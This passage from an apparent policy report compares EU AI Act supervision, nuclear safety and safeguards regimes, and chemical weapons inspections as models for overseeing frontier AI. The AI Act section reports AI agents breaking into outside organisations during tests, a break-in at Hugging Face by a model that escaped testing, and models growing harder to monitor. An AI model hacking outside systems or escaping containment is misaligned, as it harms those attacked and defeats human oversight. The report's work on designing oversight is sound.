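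The eight-week period is also short. The European Parliament says national parliaments spend too much of it on technical and legal assessment and too little on the politics, and has proposed twelve weeks instead. National parliaments sent 34 reasoned opinions in 2022, up from 9 in 2020, but the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, never drew enough of them to trigger a yellow card.

### How closely the Court of Justice looks

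Once a law is in force, a member state can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul it for breaching subsidiarity, either for itself or on behalf of its parliament. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, can also challenge laws on which the treaties require the Union to consult it.

Legal challenges based on subsidiarity have little prospect of succeeding. In two cases from the 1990s, the Court of Justice treated subsidiarity as part of the general duty to give reasons, which the Union meets if a law's introductory recitals make clear that it has respected the principle. In *Philip Morris*, a 2016 tobacco case, the judges said their task was to check whether lawmakers were "entitled to consider", on the basis of a detailed statement, that the Union could do better than the member states. Under that test, judges can accept the lawmakers'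 view if it is defensible, even if they think it is wrong.

A working paper the European Parliament published in 2021 found that the Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. It attributed this to political bias and suggested a separate subsidiarity chamber made up of the presidents of national constitutional courts. *How to Sharpen a Dull Sword*, written before the current protocol on subsidiarity existed, had already asked why the principle played such a minor role in the Court's case law.

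The Court's leniency on subsidiarity can be explained without assuming bias. Judges in Strasbourg and The Hague can read the files on what national investigators did, whereas a judge reviewing subsidiarity has to compare predictions of what 27 governments would achieve separately and together, after elected politicians have already made that comparison. The Court has also had few chances to be strict. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness notes that those entitled to sue have rarely done so. The first action on behalf of a national parliament came in August 2024, when 60 of the 577 deputies in the French National Assembly used a right under the French constitution to challenge a regulation on asylum and migration.

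### Who supervises what under the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act gave two main reasons for acting at Union level. First, member states could not achieve the Act's aims alone, because AI often relies on large and varied datasets and can be part of any product that circulates freely in the internal market. Second, differing national rules would obstruct that circulation. These reasons support common rules but do not settle who should enforce them, and the Act leaves enforcement to national authorities for most AI systems.

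General-purpose models are the exception. These versatile models underlie many different products and include every frontier model on the European market. The 2021 proposal had no separate regime for them. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations and gave the Commission exclusive power to supervise it, with the stated aim of making the best use of expertise concentrated at Union level. The Commission supervises the regime through its AI Office.

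*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 and moved more work from member states to the EU level. The work is now divided as follows:

| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| AI systems that a company builds on its own or its group's general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
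| Most other AI systems | National authorities |
| AI systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

For example, if the developer of a model also runs a chatbot built on it, the AI Office supervises both. If an unrelated company rents the model and builds its own chatbot, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the chatbot.

The recitals of the 2026 amendment justify the shift by the need for coherent supervision and the reach and impact of these systems. For the largest platforms, they also cite the potential for "complex and large societal harms" and the Commission's existing supervision of these companies under the Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise systems in fields that have their own specialised supervisors, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance and the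 courts. The reasoning closely follows Article 5(3) in relying on scale and effects, and it did not require anyone to show that a national authority had mishandled a case.

The AI Act reverses the order of a domestic-first clause for systems under the AI Office's supervision. A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company and describes the facts. The AI Office then has up to four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't. Because the AI Office has exclusive competence, a national authority whose request is refused presumably cannot itself enforce the Act against that company.

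Member states have also been slow to set up national authorities. According to the amendment, this delay and late technical standards caused problems in applying the rules on high-risk AI systems. Lawmakers responded by postponing those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The AI Office had no power to stand in for a missing national authority, so the countries that were ready had to wait for those that were not. A frontier AI treaty that relies on national agencies could stall in the same way.

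### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists its powers to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the Union. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a separate regulation, in force since 10 August, on how developers must give evaluators technical access and how the Commission selects independent experts.

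According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a scientific panel of outside experts can issue an alert about a model by simple majority. The alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures.

The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over the AI systems it supervises. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They may also order the company to keep data. This order resembles the steps an International Criminal Court prosecutor can take to preserve evidence, but the AI Office does not need a judge's permission. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's approval to enter, the national judge may check that the coercion is neither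 arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is needed. Only the Court of Justice can rule on the inspection's legality.

The Commission first used its powers over models within a month of their taking effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which under the rules for AI systems means that the company need not reply. But Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding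 and warns of fines for ignoring them.

The safety questions followed incidents in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models but did not name the providers.

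By late November the Commission was asking the two companies further questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Nearly four months after gaining its powers, and longer after the incidents, the Commission was still collecting facts from the companies. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups urged the Commission to escalate if necessary, first to evaluations and then to fines and removal from the market. Their more serious complaint was that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the Union needs the capacity to check those declarations. In September the Commission was still building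 its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety before the powers took effect. Central supervision removes the wait for national authorities, but the central body can still be short of staff.

### Models that never reach the market

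The AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendment kept this wording. A developer can train a model and use it in-house for months to write code or run experiments without placing it on the market.

Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the AI Act, so the Act may not cover an incident in a controlled test at all. He adds that the Digital Services Act has limited application to an internal model that is not part of a regulated platform or search engine. Other lawyers whom Constantin cites reach the same conclusion from the AI Act's exemption for research.

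The Commission reads its powers more broadly. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official's example was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Punto Informatico expects this interpretation to lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

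The Commission's reading makes practical sense, since an attack by a model does the same harm whether or not the model was for sale. But the text makes the Act's application depend on a company's decision to supply a model, and an escape is hardly such a decision. Even if its reading prevails, the Commission would gain authority over an unreleased model only after containment had failed. Before then, it could require better containment only indirectly, through the security duties that apply to models the same company already sells in Europe.

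Subsidiarity cannot fill this gap, because it helps lawmakers choose which of two levels should adopt a proposed measure and has no effect when neither level is acting. By contrast, the International Criminal Court can take a case if no state with jurisdiction is acting on it. A domestic-first clause could likewise allow international action on unreleased models when no state acts, but only if the treaty covered those models from the start. If negotiators copied the AI Act's scope, a host state would have no duty to investigate an unreleased model and so could not fail in that duty.

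### States without a common court, legislature or budget

Much of the European arrangement depends on institutions that the parties to a global AI treaty would not have. Member states accept that they can be outvoted even when their parliaments object, as several did over posted workers. They also accept the Court of Justice's rulings, and their police help the AI Office's inspectors gain entry. Without a shared legislature to compare national with international action and a court to make the final decision, each government would apply the test in Article 5(3) for itself, and a host state could declare that it was able to achieve the aim alone.

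The test also works only if governments agree on an aim, because it compares how well each level would achieve "the objectives of the proposed action". The main powers rank their aims differently and disagree on whether global harmonisation is desirable at all, according to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft. The paper describes US federal policy as increasingly concerned with winning a race against China, and China's system as one in which firms serve the state's objectives. Smaller technological powers, such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, favour multilateral rules, preferably soft ones.

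European governments also gave up less than the United States or China would by taking the same step. Most frontier developers are American, so few member states gave up control of a national champion when they handed supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission. The United States or China would be letting outsiders supervise their own most valuable companies. The EU is therefore good evidence that states will pool supervision of imported technology, but much weaker evidence that states hosting the developers will do so.

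Some of the EU's rules could work without shared institutions. A treaty could require the international body to publish its reasons, with figures where possible, before it takes over a task. It could copy the four-month limit for answering a national authority's request, though four months is long for an ongoing incident. An order to keep data is easy to write into a treaty and easy to obey. The AI Office can also recover the costs of its enforcement work from companies that break the rules. A similar power might suit an international body with no budget of its own, if national governments agreed to collect the money.

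The Union's leverage over American developers comes from its market, and other importing countries could pool their markets in the same way without any host state's permission. They could keep a model out until its developer had answered their questions. But a company can withhold its most dangerous model from those markets and still run it at home. The AI Office also has no right of entry outside the Union, so inspectors who need to see computers in Texas must rely on the company or the American authorities to let them in.

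## Nuclear safety and nuclear safeguards

Many governments already let foreign inspectors into sensitive industrial sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, inspects nuclear plants in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium to a bomb. Diplomats call these checks safeguards. The IAEA has no comparable right to inspect reactors for the risk of a meltdown. That risk falls under nuclear safety, which governments regulate almost entirely themselves. In both fields the state acts first, by licensing its reactors and keeping accounts of its nuclear material, but outsiders have a right to check only the accounts.

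### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) makes the state with jurisdiction over a nuclear installation responsible for its safety. A power station stands in one country, so the responsible state is rarely in doubt, whereas an AI developer and its data centres may be in different countries. The Convention came into force on 24 October 1996 and had 77 parties by early 2015, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015).

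Each party must adopt safety rules, license its nuclear power plants, inspect them and enforce the licence terms, revoking licences if necessary. It must give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Article 8 also requires an "effective separation" between the regulator and any organisation that promotes nuclear energy. A state planning a new plant must consult neighbouring parties that an accident would probably affect. If they ask, it must give them enough information to assess the danger themselves, but they cannot veto the plant.

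The duties are weaker where compliance would be expensive. A state must urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements to an old plant, and if it cannot bring the plant up to standard, it should plan to shut it down. But it may consider its energy needs, the alternatives, and the social and economic effects when it sets the shutdown date. A government that wants to keep an old reactor running can usually justify doing so on one of these grounds.

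The parties check on one another through peer review. At least every three years, each government submits a report on how it has carried out its duties, and the other governments read it, ask questions and discuss it at a meeting in Vienna. The debates are confidential, but the public gets a summary. The parties must adopt this summary by consensus, so any government can block wording that embarrasses it. The IAEA, as secretariat, organises the meetings and circulates the papers. If two parties disagree about what the Convention requires, they must consult each other, but it provides no court, inspection or penalty if the consultation fails.

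The Convention's preamble calls it an "incentive" convention. Burns (2012), in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, explains that the nuclear safety conventions state general principles and rely on peer review to encourage governments to meet them. This arrangement is weaker than a domestic-first clause because no international body would act if the state failed. One advantage of peer review is that officials may admit a weakness to fellow regulators behind closed doors that they would deny to a body with the power to shut their plant.

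### What Fukushima revealed

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck north-eastern Japan. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant lost its connection to the electricity grid, and a tsunami up to 15 metres high then disabled all but one of its diesel generators. Operators lost adequate cooling in one reactor within hours and in two more within three days, and the fuel in all three was damaged. More than 160,000 people fled nearby towns, according to The Japan Times (2015). Burns quotes an IAEA assessment that engineers normally consider earthquakes and floods separately when they assess a plant's design. At Fukushima, the two together disabled every basic safety function.

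The accident also drew attention to Japan's regulator. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear energy (World Nuclear News, *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator*). This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Article 8. Outsiders could have seen the problem from an organisation chart. Japan had been a party to the Convention since it came into force, but the regulator stayed inside the ministry through four review meetings before the accident. Other governments could ask about it, but they had no power to find Japan in breach or order a change.

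Burns concludes that the accident exposed no gap in the principles of nuclear safety, only a need to apply them more vigilantly. He is right about the principles, since the rule on separation already existed. But the only authority that could enforce that rule against Japan's government was the government itself.

In September 2012, soon after the accident, Japan set up a new Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry. In 2016 an IAEA team of 19 experts from 17 countries and five of the agency's own staff reviewed the new body. The team found it independent and transparent, qualities that NBC Bay Area describes as crucial and missing before the disaster. It also found that Japan had not changed its law on on-site inspections. It advised that the authority needed stronger inspections and more competent staff, but Japan was free to ignore this advice.

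Other governments acted too. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, said in 2015 that nearly all parties with nuclear power plants had reassessed them or promised to do so. Peer pressure and fear can evidently lead to a good deal of national action after a disaster, though the Japanese case suggests that peer pressure alone achieves much less beforehand.

### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

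In December 2013, Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to the Convention's article on design and construction. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) on the conference that considered the proposal gives its wording. It would have required states to ensure that power plants were designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. The proposal's next sentence was more contentious because it applied the same objectives to existing plants, to identify and carry out safety improvements.

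A two-thirds majority of the parties voting at a review meeting in spring 2014 agreed to hold the conference, but the United States and Russia opposed the amendment. The Japan Times reports that opponents argued parliamentary ratification would delay it for years. This was a fair point, because a partly ratified amendment would have left some states under stricter rules than others. An analyst quoted by Swissinfo raised a more commercial concern, saying that cheap natural gas had already put the US nuclear industry under great pressure and that the cost of upgrades after Fukushima could cause it to collapse.

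The negotiators decided to proceed by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto. On 9 February 2015, after at least eight preparatory sessions, the parties met for one day and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety in place of the amendment. The Declaration keeps much of the Swiss objective for new plants. Under it, existing plants should have regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, made "in a timely manner". These principles are meant to guide governments "as appropriate" and are not legally binding. But governments agreed to cover the principles in their national reports and to have their peers review the technical standards they used.

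Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, gave two accounts of the result. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that without support from the major nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide had not been achieved. In ENSI's press release *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the Declaration a success for nuclear safety worldwide. His earlier remark to Bloomberg seems more accurate, because the binding duty at old plants, the part that would have cost their owners money, was dropped from the text.

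### How the IAEA checks a state's accounts

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Each country negotiates its own agreement based on the IAEA's model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

The state divides its facilities into accounting areas, measures the nuclear material that enters and leaves each one, takes stock periodically and reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then examine the records, check that the instruments are accurate, take samples and make their own measurements. They must make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily, but they do not have to accept any of its figures without checking them.

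For each area, the agency calculates how much material is unaccounted for. Leaving aside corrections for differences between what a shipper and a receiver have measured, the sum is

M = (B + R − S) − E

where B is the opening stock, R the material received or produced, S the material shipped or used up, and E the amount actually found at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg. If inspectors find 109 kg, 1 kg is missing. That may mean nothing if the measurements are accurate only to within 2 kg, but it needs an explanation if they are accurate to within 0.2 kg. The agency must therefore state the limits of accuracy along with the result.

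The model agreement also protects states from excessive inspection. At plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, other than reactors and sealed stores, the normal ceiling on routine inspection is 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in kilograms adjusted for the type of material. Quadrupling the material therefore only doubles the ceiling, from 600 person-days at 400 of these "effective kilograms" to 1,200 at 1,600. When deciding how much inspection to carry out within the ceiling, the agency must consider how effective and independent the national accounting system is. A state can earn lighter inspection by keeping good accounts, much as national courts can earn deference from the European Court of Human Rights by weighing a case carefully.

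States can also object to individual inspectors, though the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member governments sit, can take up repeated refusals. They can send officials to accompany the inspectors, and can insist that the agency view especially sensitive design information on their own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. The IAEA also commits to helping states set up competent safeguards authorities and accounting systems, whereas the International Criminal Court's prosecutor left that kind of support to donors.

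INFCIRC/153 gives national authorities the first part of the safeguards work, but the IAEA does not have to wait for them to fail before it inspects. Its inspectors come every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so an ordinary visit implies no accusation, and the agency already knows the plant when something goes wrong.

### Special inspections and referral to the Security Council

Routine inspectors may visit only "strategic points" agreed in advance and see only the relevant records. If the IAEA considers the information it receives inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, which may cover other places and documents. The agency and the state must consult at once, and the state must agree to any extra access.

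If the state refuses access, the Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it without delay, even while the two sides are in arbitration over what the agreement means. If the agency still cannot verify that no material has gone missing, the Board may report this to the IAEA's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration.

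Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA Board can act when inspectors are unable to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. It doesn't have to prove diversion, so a government that locks out the inspectors cannot rely on the lack of evidence. This is the most useful provision in INFCIRC/153 for an AI treaty, because a host state could otherwise block access to a developer's logs and then point out that nobody had proved an incident.

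### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and before the 1991 Gulf War IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, twice a year. Thorne (1992) notes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the areas Iraq had declared there covered little more than a quarter of the site. According to the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, the agency consistently rated Iraq's compliance as "exemplary". Iraq did comply at some locations, but it was trying to build a bomb at others.

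In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered the country to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons, and sent the IAEA to inspect known and suspected sites. On 18 April Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material, and nine days later it admitted to some. In June, guards at a military camp kept inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment they were looking for was gone. At another camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment for enriching uranium.

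On 7 July 1991, Iraq declared three enrichment methods. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. In September, inspectors found a progress report on the design of a nuclear weapon, and Iraqi officials held them in a Baghdad car park for days to get the documents back.

The accounts for Iraq's declared material could have balanced exactly without revealing the programme. Inspectors found it because governments gave them intelligence, including reconnaissance photographs, and because a defeated country under sanctions could not refuse them for long. Iraq shows how a system that verifies declarations can fail, but it is poor evidence that an international body could do as well in a state that had not just lost a war.

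### North Korea's refusal

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but it took more than six years, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). In May 1992, North Korea submitted its first report, which mentioned a small amount of plutonium that it said it had separated from spent fuel in a single operation in 1990.

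Inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium and nuclear waste did not match. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, compared them to two gloves from different pairs in his briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The samples suggested several reprocessing operations, and therefore more plutonium than North Korea had declared. Satellite pictures also showed two probable waste stores that were missing from its report. One was a building whose lower storey was hidden by landscaping, and the other was a site that had been covered with earth and planted with trees. Samples from them could have shown whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

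Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought would be easier for North Korea to accept. When that failed, he requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. The Board backed Blix on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA replied that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the withdrawal took effect. On 1 April, 51 days after the request, the Board found North Korea in breach and referred it to the Security Council.

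On 11 May, 91 days after Blix's request, the Council adopted a resolution that called on North Korea to comply (UN Security Council, *Note by the Secretary-General*, 1993) but imposed no sanctions. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Pakistan abstained. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In May 1994 it unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history, which was their other way of working out how much plutonium it had made.

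The United States then negotiated a deal in which North Korea agreed to freeze its programme and a US-led consortium was to supply two modern reactors at a cost of about $4 billion. Inspectors would not get access to the two waste sites until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which observers took to mean a wait of at least five to seven years. Fischer thought these terms worth accepting if the deal had really ended a weapons programme. The deal did not end it, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

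The IAEA had done its part well. Its inspectors caught a false declaration within months, and its Board acted within weeks. But only the Security Council could impose a serious penalty, and its members had to weigh a safeguards breach against the risk of war. An AI treaty that also referred breaches to the Council would face a further difficulty, because the United States and China, the main host states, can both veto its resolutions.

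### Wider access under the Additional Protocol

In May 1997, the IAEA's Board approved a Model Additional Protocol to deal with undeclared nuclear activities. The Congressional Research Service (2017) traces it to the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme. A state that joins must describe its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, along with research that uses no nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*, it must also declare the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment.

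Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to more places, either to confirm that there is no undeclared material or to resolve a question about what the state has reported. At locations the state has never declared, they may collect environmental samples. The notice periods come from INFCIRC/153, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) and the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*:

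| Type of access | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection of most facilities, including reactors | One week |
| Routine inspection of other plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| A random share of routine inspections | None |
| Special inspection | As soon as possible after consulting the state |
| Additional Protocol: most complementary access | 24 hours |
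| Additional Protocol: any place on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |

The two-hour rule leaves little time to empty a building when inspectors are already on site. Before the Protocol, special inspections were so rare that asking for one amounted to an accusation, and Fischer calls the procedure "very confrontational". The Protocol lets an inspector ask to see a workshop as part of the ordinary job.

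Joining the Protocol is voluntary, but it binds a state once it is in force there. The IAEA counted 141 states with a protocol in force at the end of March 2023. This is a large number for such an intrusive arrangement, but a government with a secret nuclear programme has an obvious reason not to join.

### Why states accepted checks on weapons but not on accidents

A state that opens its plants to IAEA inspectors loses some secrecy, but in return it learns whether its neighbours are building a bomb. It gets less in return for accepting safety inspections. Most governments already assume that their neighbours want to avoid an accident, because the people near the reactor would suffer first. Nearly everyone who fled Fukushima lived in Japan, so Japan's government had strong reasons to be careful, and other governments could assume that these were enough.

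INFCIRC/153 and the Swiss amendment also differed in which countries they burdened. INFCIRC/153 was written for states without nuclear weapons, so the United States and the Soviet Union could press for strict safeguards without having to accept them at home. The Swiss amendment would have applied to American and Russian reactors. The US government later signed its own Additional Protocol, partly to show other countries that it wasn't seeking a commercial advantage over them, though as a nuclear-weapon state it had no obligation to accept safeguards.

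Safeguards are also easier to inspect internationally because plutonium can be weighed. Two inspectors with good instruments should get much the same result, whatever they think of the government concerned. Safety requires more judgement. Whether an improvement to a 40-year-old reactor is "reasonably practicable" depends on cost, alternatives and attitudes to risk, and governments are reluctant to let foreigners make that judgement for them.

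These explanations overlap, and no single episode can distinguish between them. The Swiss episode most supports the cost explanation, since the United States accepted a similar objective once it was no longer binding on old plants. Dislike of inspectors cannot explain that outcome, because the amendment did not provide for any. States have also not been eager to pay for accidents. Burns notes that several detailed conventions cover liability for nuclear damage, and that the main obstacle has been getting enough countries to join them.

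### Which regime frontier AI resembles

Various politicians and executives have called for an "IAEA for AI", which could mean a corps of inspectors or the secretariat of a peer-review meeting. The risks of frontier AI look more like those covered by the Convention on Nuclear Safety than those covered by safeguards. When a model breaks out of a test, its developer usually did not intend it, and deciding whether the developer took enough care requires engineering judgement. Host states also want their AI companies to prosper, much as Japan's ministry wanted nuclear power to prosper.

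Peer review is tolerable for reactors because the host state is assumed to bear much of the harm from an accident. But that assumption is weaker for AI, where the host state may escape much of the harm. Governments also suspect one another of secret progress in AI, as they do with weapons. Frontier AI is therefore largely a safety problem that calls for safeguards-style checks, and the nuclear regimes offer no working example of that combination.

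Some nuclear safeguards and safety methods would transfer to AI. A host state could keep a register of large computing clusters and the training runs on them, which international inspectors could compare with chip deliveries, electricity use and the machines on site. Inspectors could examine a model on the developer's premises, as the IAEA does with sensitive designs, so that no copy had to go abroad. The treaty could require the host state to separate its AI regulator from the ministry that promotes the industry. Given Japan's experience, an outside body would need the power to determine whether the state had done so, and some proposals would have such a body certify national AI regulators.

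The analogy fails for material accounting. Inspectors can detect the theft of a kilogram of plutonium because the plant has a kilogram less, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors can count chips, but a chip count doesn't show what a company trained on them or how the model behaves. Concealment is also easier with AI. Blix told the Security Council that separating one kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is why North Korea needed buildings to hide it. A developer can delete a log in seconds and leave no physical waste for inspectors to find, so even two hours' notice could be too long unless the company already had a duty to preserve its records.

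Safeguards also apply mainly to countries that agreed not to have nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to apply them to the countries that lead in frontier AI. AI inspectors would need to visit the United States and China first, and neither country has ever accepted the full INFCIRC/153 system for its own nuclear programme.

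## National authorities and challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same ban on all 193 of its parties, including the United States, China and Russia, unlike the nuclear bargain, in which a few countries kept their weapons and the rest accepted inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice international search of any place under the other state's control. The requesting government does not have to let the suspected state investigate itself first. In nearly thirty years, no government appears to have requested a challenge inspection.

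### Who does what

States do most of the daily work of carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article VII requires each state to pass laws that apply the treaty's ban at home, so that a chemist who makes nerve agent for an attack commits a crime under national law. Each state also sets up a National Authority to collect information from industry and deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the intergovernmental body in The Hague that oversees the treaty. Under Article VI, states declare plants that handle certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations.

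In Britain, companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must report what they do and let OPCW inspectors in, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Anyone producing, possessing or using the most toxic ones needs a licence. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. The OPCW could hardly do this work itself in 193 countries, and it has no direct legal power over private companies, so its routine inspections depend on national law.

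The inspectors also depend on governments to declare the right plants on time. Seventy-two states filed their declarations for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, down from 76 the year before (OPCW, 2026). Six of the 72 had nothing to declare.

### Article IX, step by step

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out what a government can do when it doubts another's compliance. Governments "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to settle the matter between themselves. A government that receives a question must send enough information to answer it within ten days and explain how this information resolves the doubt. The two governments can also agree to arrange their own inspection.

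A government can instead send its question through the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states. If the government finds the reply inadequate, it can ask for more information, and the Council can have experts examine the evidence and write a factual report. If the government is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council and, after 60 days, a special session of all the parties. Both bodies can only recommend measures at these sessions.

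None of these provisions delays an inspection, though they look like the start of a domestic-first clause. The paragraph on talking first uses the word "should" and expressly preserves the right to request a challenge inspection. A government can therefore request one without holding talks, and the accused state cannot use the lack of talks as a reason to keep inspectors out.

To start a challenge inspection, a government sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and prepares a team. The Council follows the case, but its discussions must not delay the inspection.

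| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A state answers another state's direct question | 10 days |
| The Council forwards a question to the state concerned | 24 hours |
| That state replies to the Council | 10 days |
| The Council passes on the reply | 24 hours |
| The questioner can request a special session of all parties | After 60 days, or earlier if urgent |
| The Council can stop a challenge inspection | Within 12 hours of receiving the request |
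| The inspected state gets notice before the team lands | At least 12 hours |

The Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and only by a three-quarters majority of all its members, or 31 of 41. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so nine abstentions are enough for it to go ahead. If the Convention had required the same majority to approve an inspection, 11 reluctant governments could have blocked it. Negotiators of an AI treaty who fear political obstruction should probably copy this default before anything else in Article IX.

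The host state gets twelve hours' notice of the team's planned arrival at the point of entry, which may be an airport far from the site. After arriving, the inspectors still have to agree with the host state on what they will see.

### Managed access

Diplomats call the compromise between inspection and secrecy "managed access". The inspected state must let inspectors into the site, but only to establish facts relevant to the suspicion. It may protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. If it offers less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way of establishing the facts.

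Suppose inspectors want to enter a building where an army also repairs radar equipment. The army could cover the equipment and let the inspectors take samples from the floor and drains. If it covers half the building, the inspectors can record that, because their final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The state must also make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance.

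Managed access would suit some AI inspections. A developer could show inspectors the logs of a suspicious run after removing unrelated customers' data. But inspectors may also need to understand how a company trained a model, which may be its most valuable secret. Chemical inspectors can look for traces of a nerve agent without learning how a factory makes its other products. An AI treaty would have to specify whether the inspectors' access or the company's secrecy takes priority.

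### Two rounds of questions about Alexei Navalny

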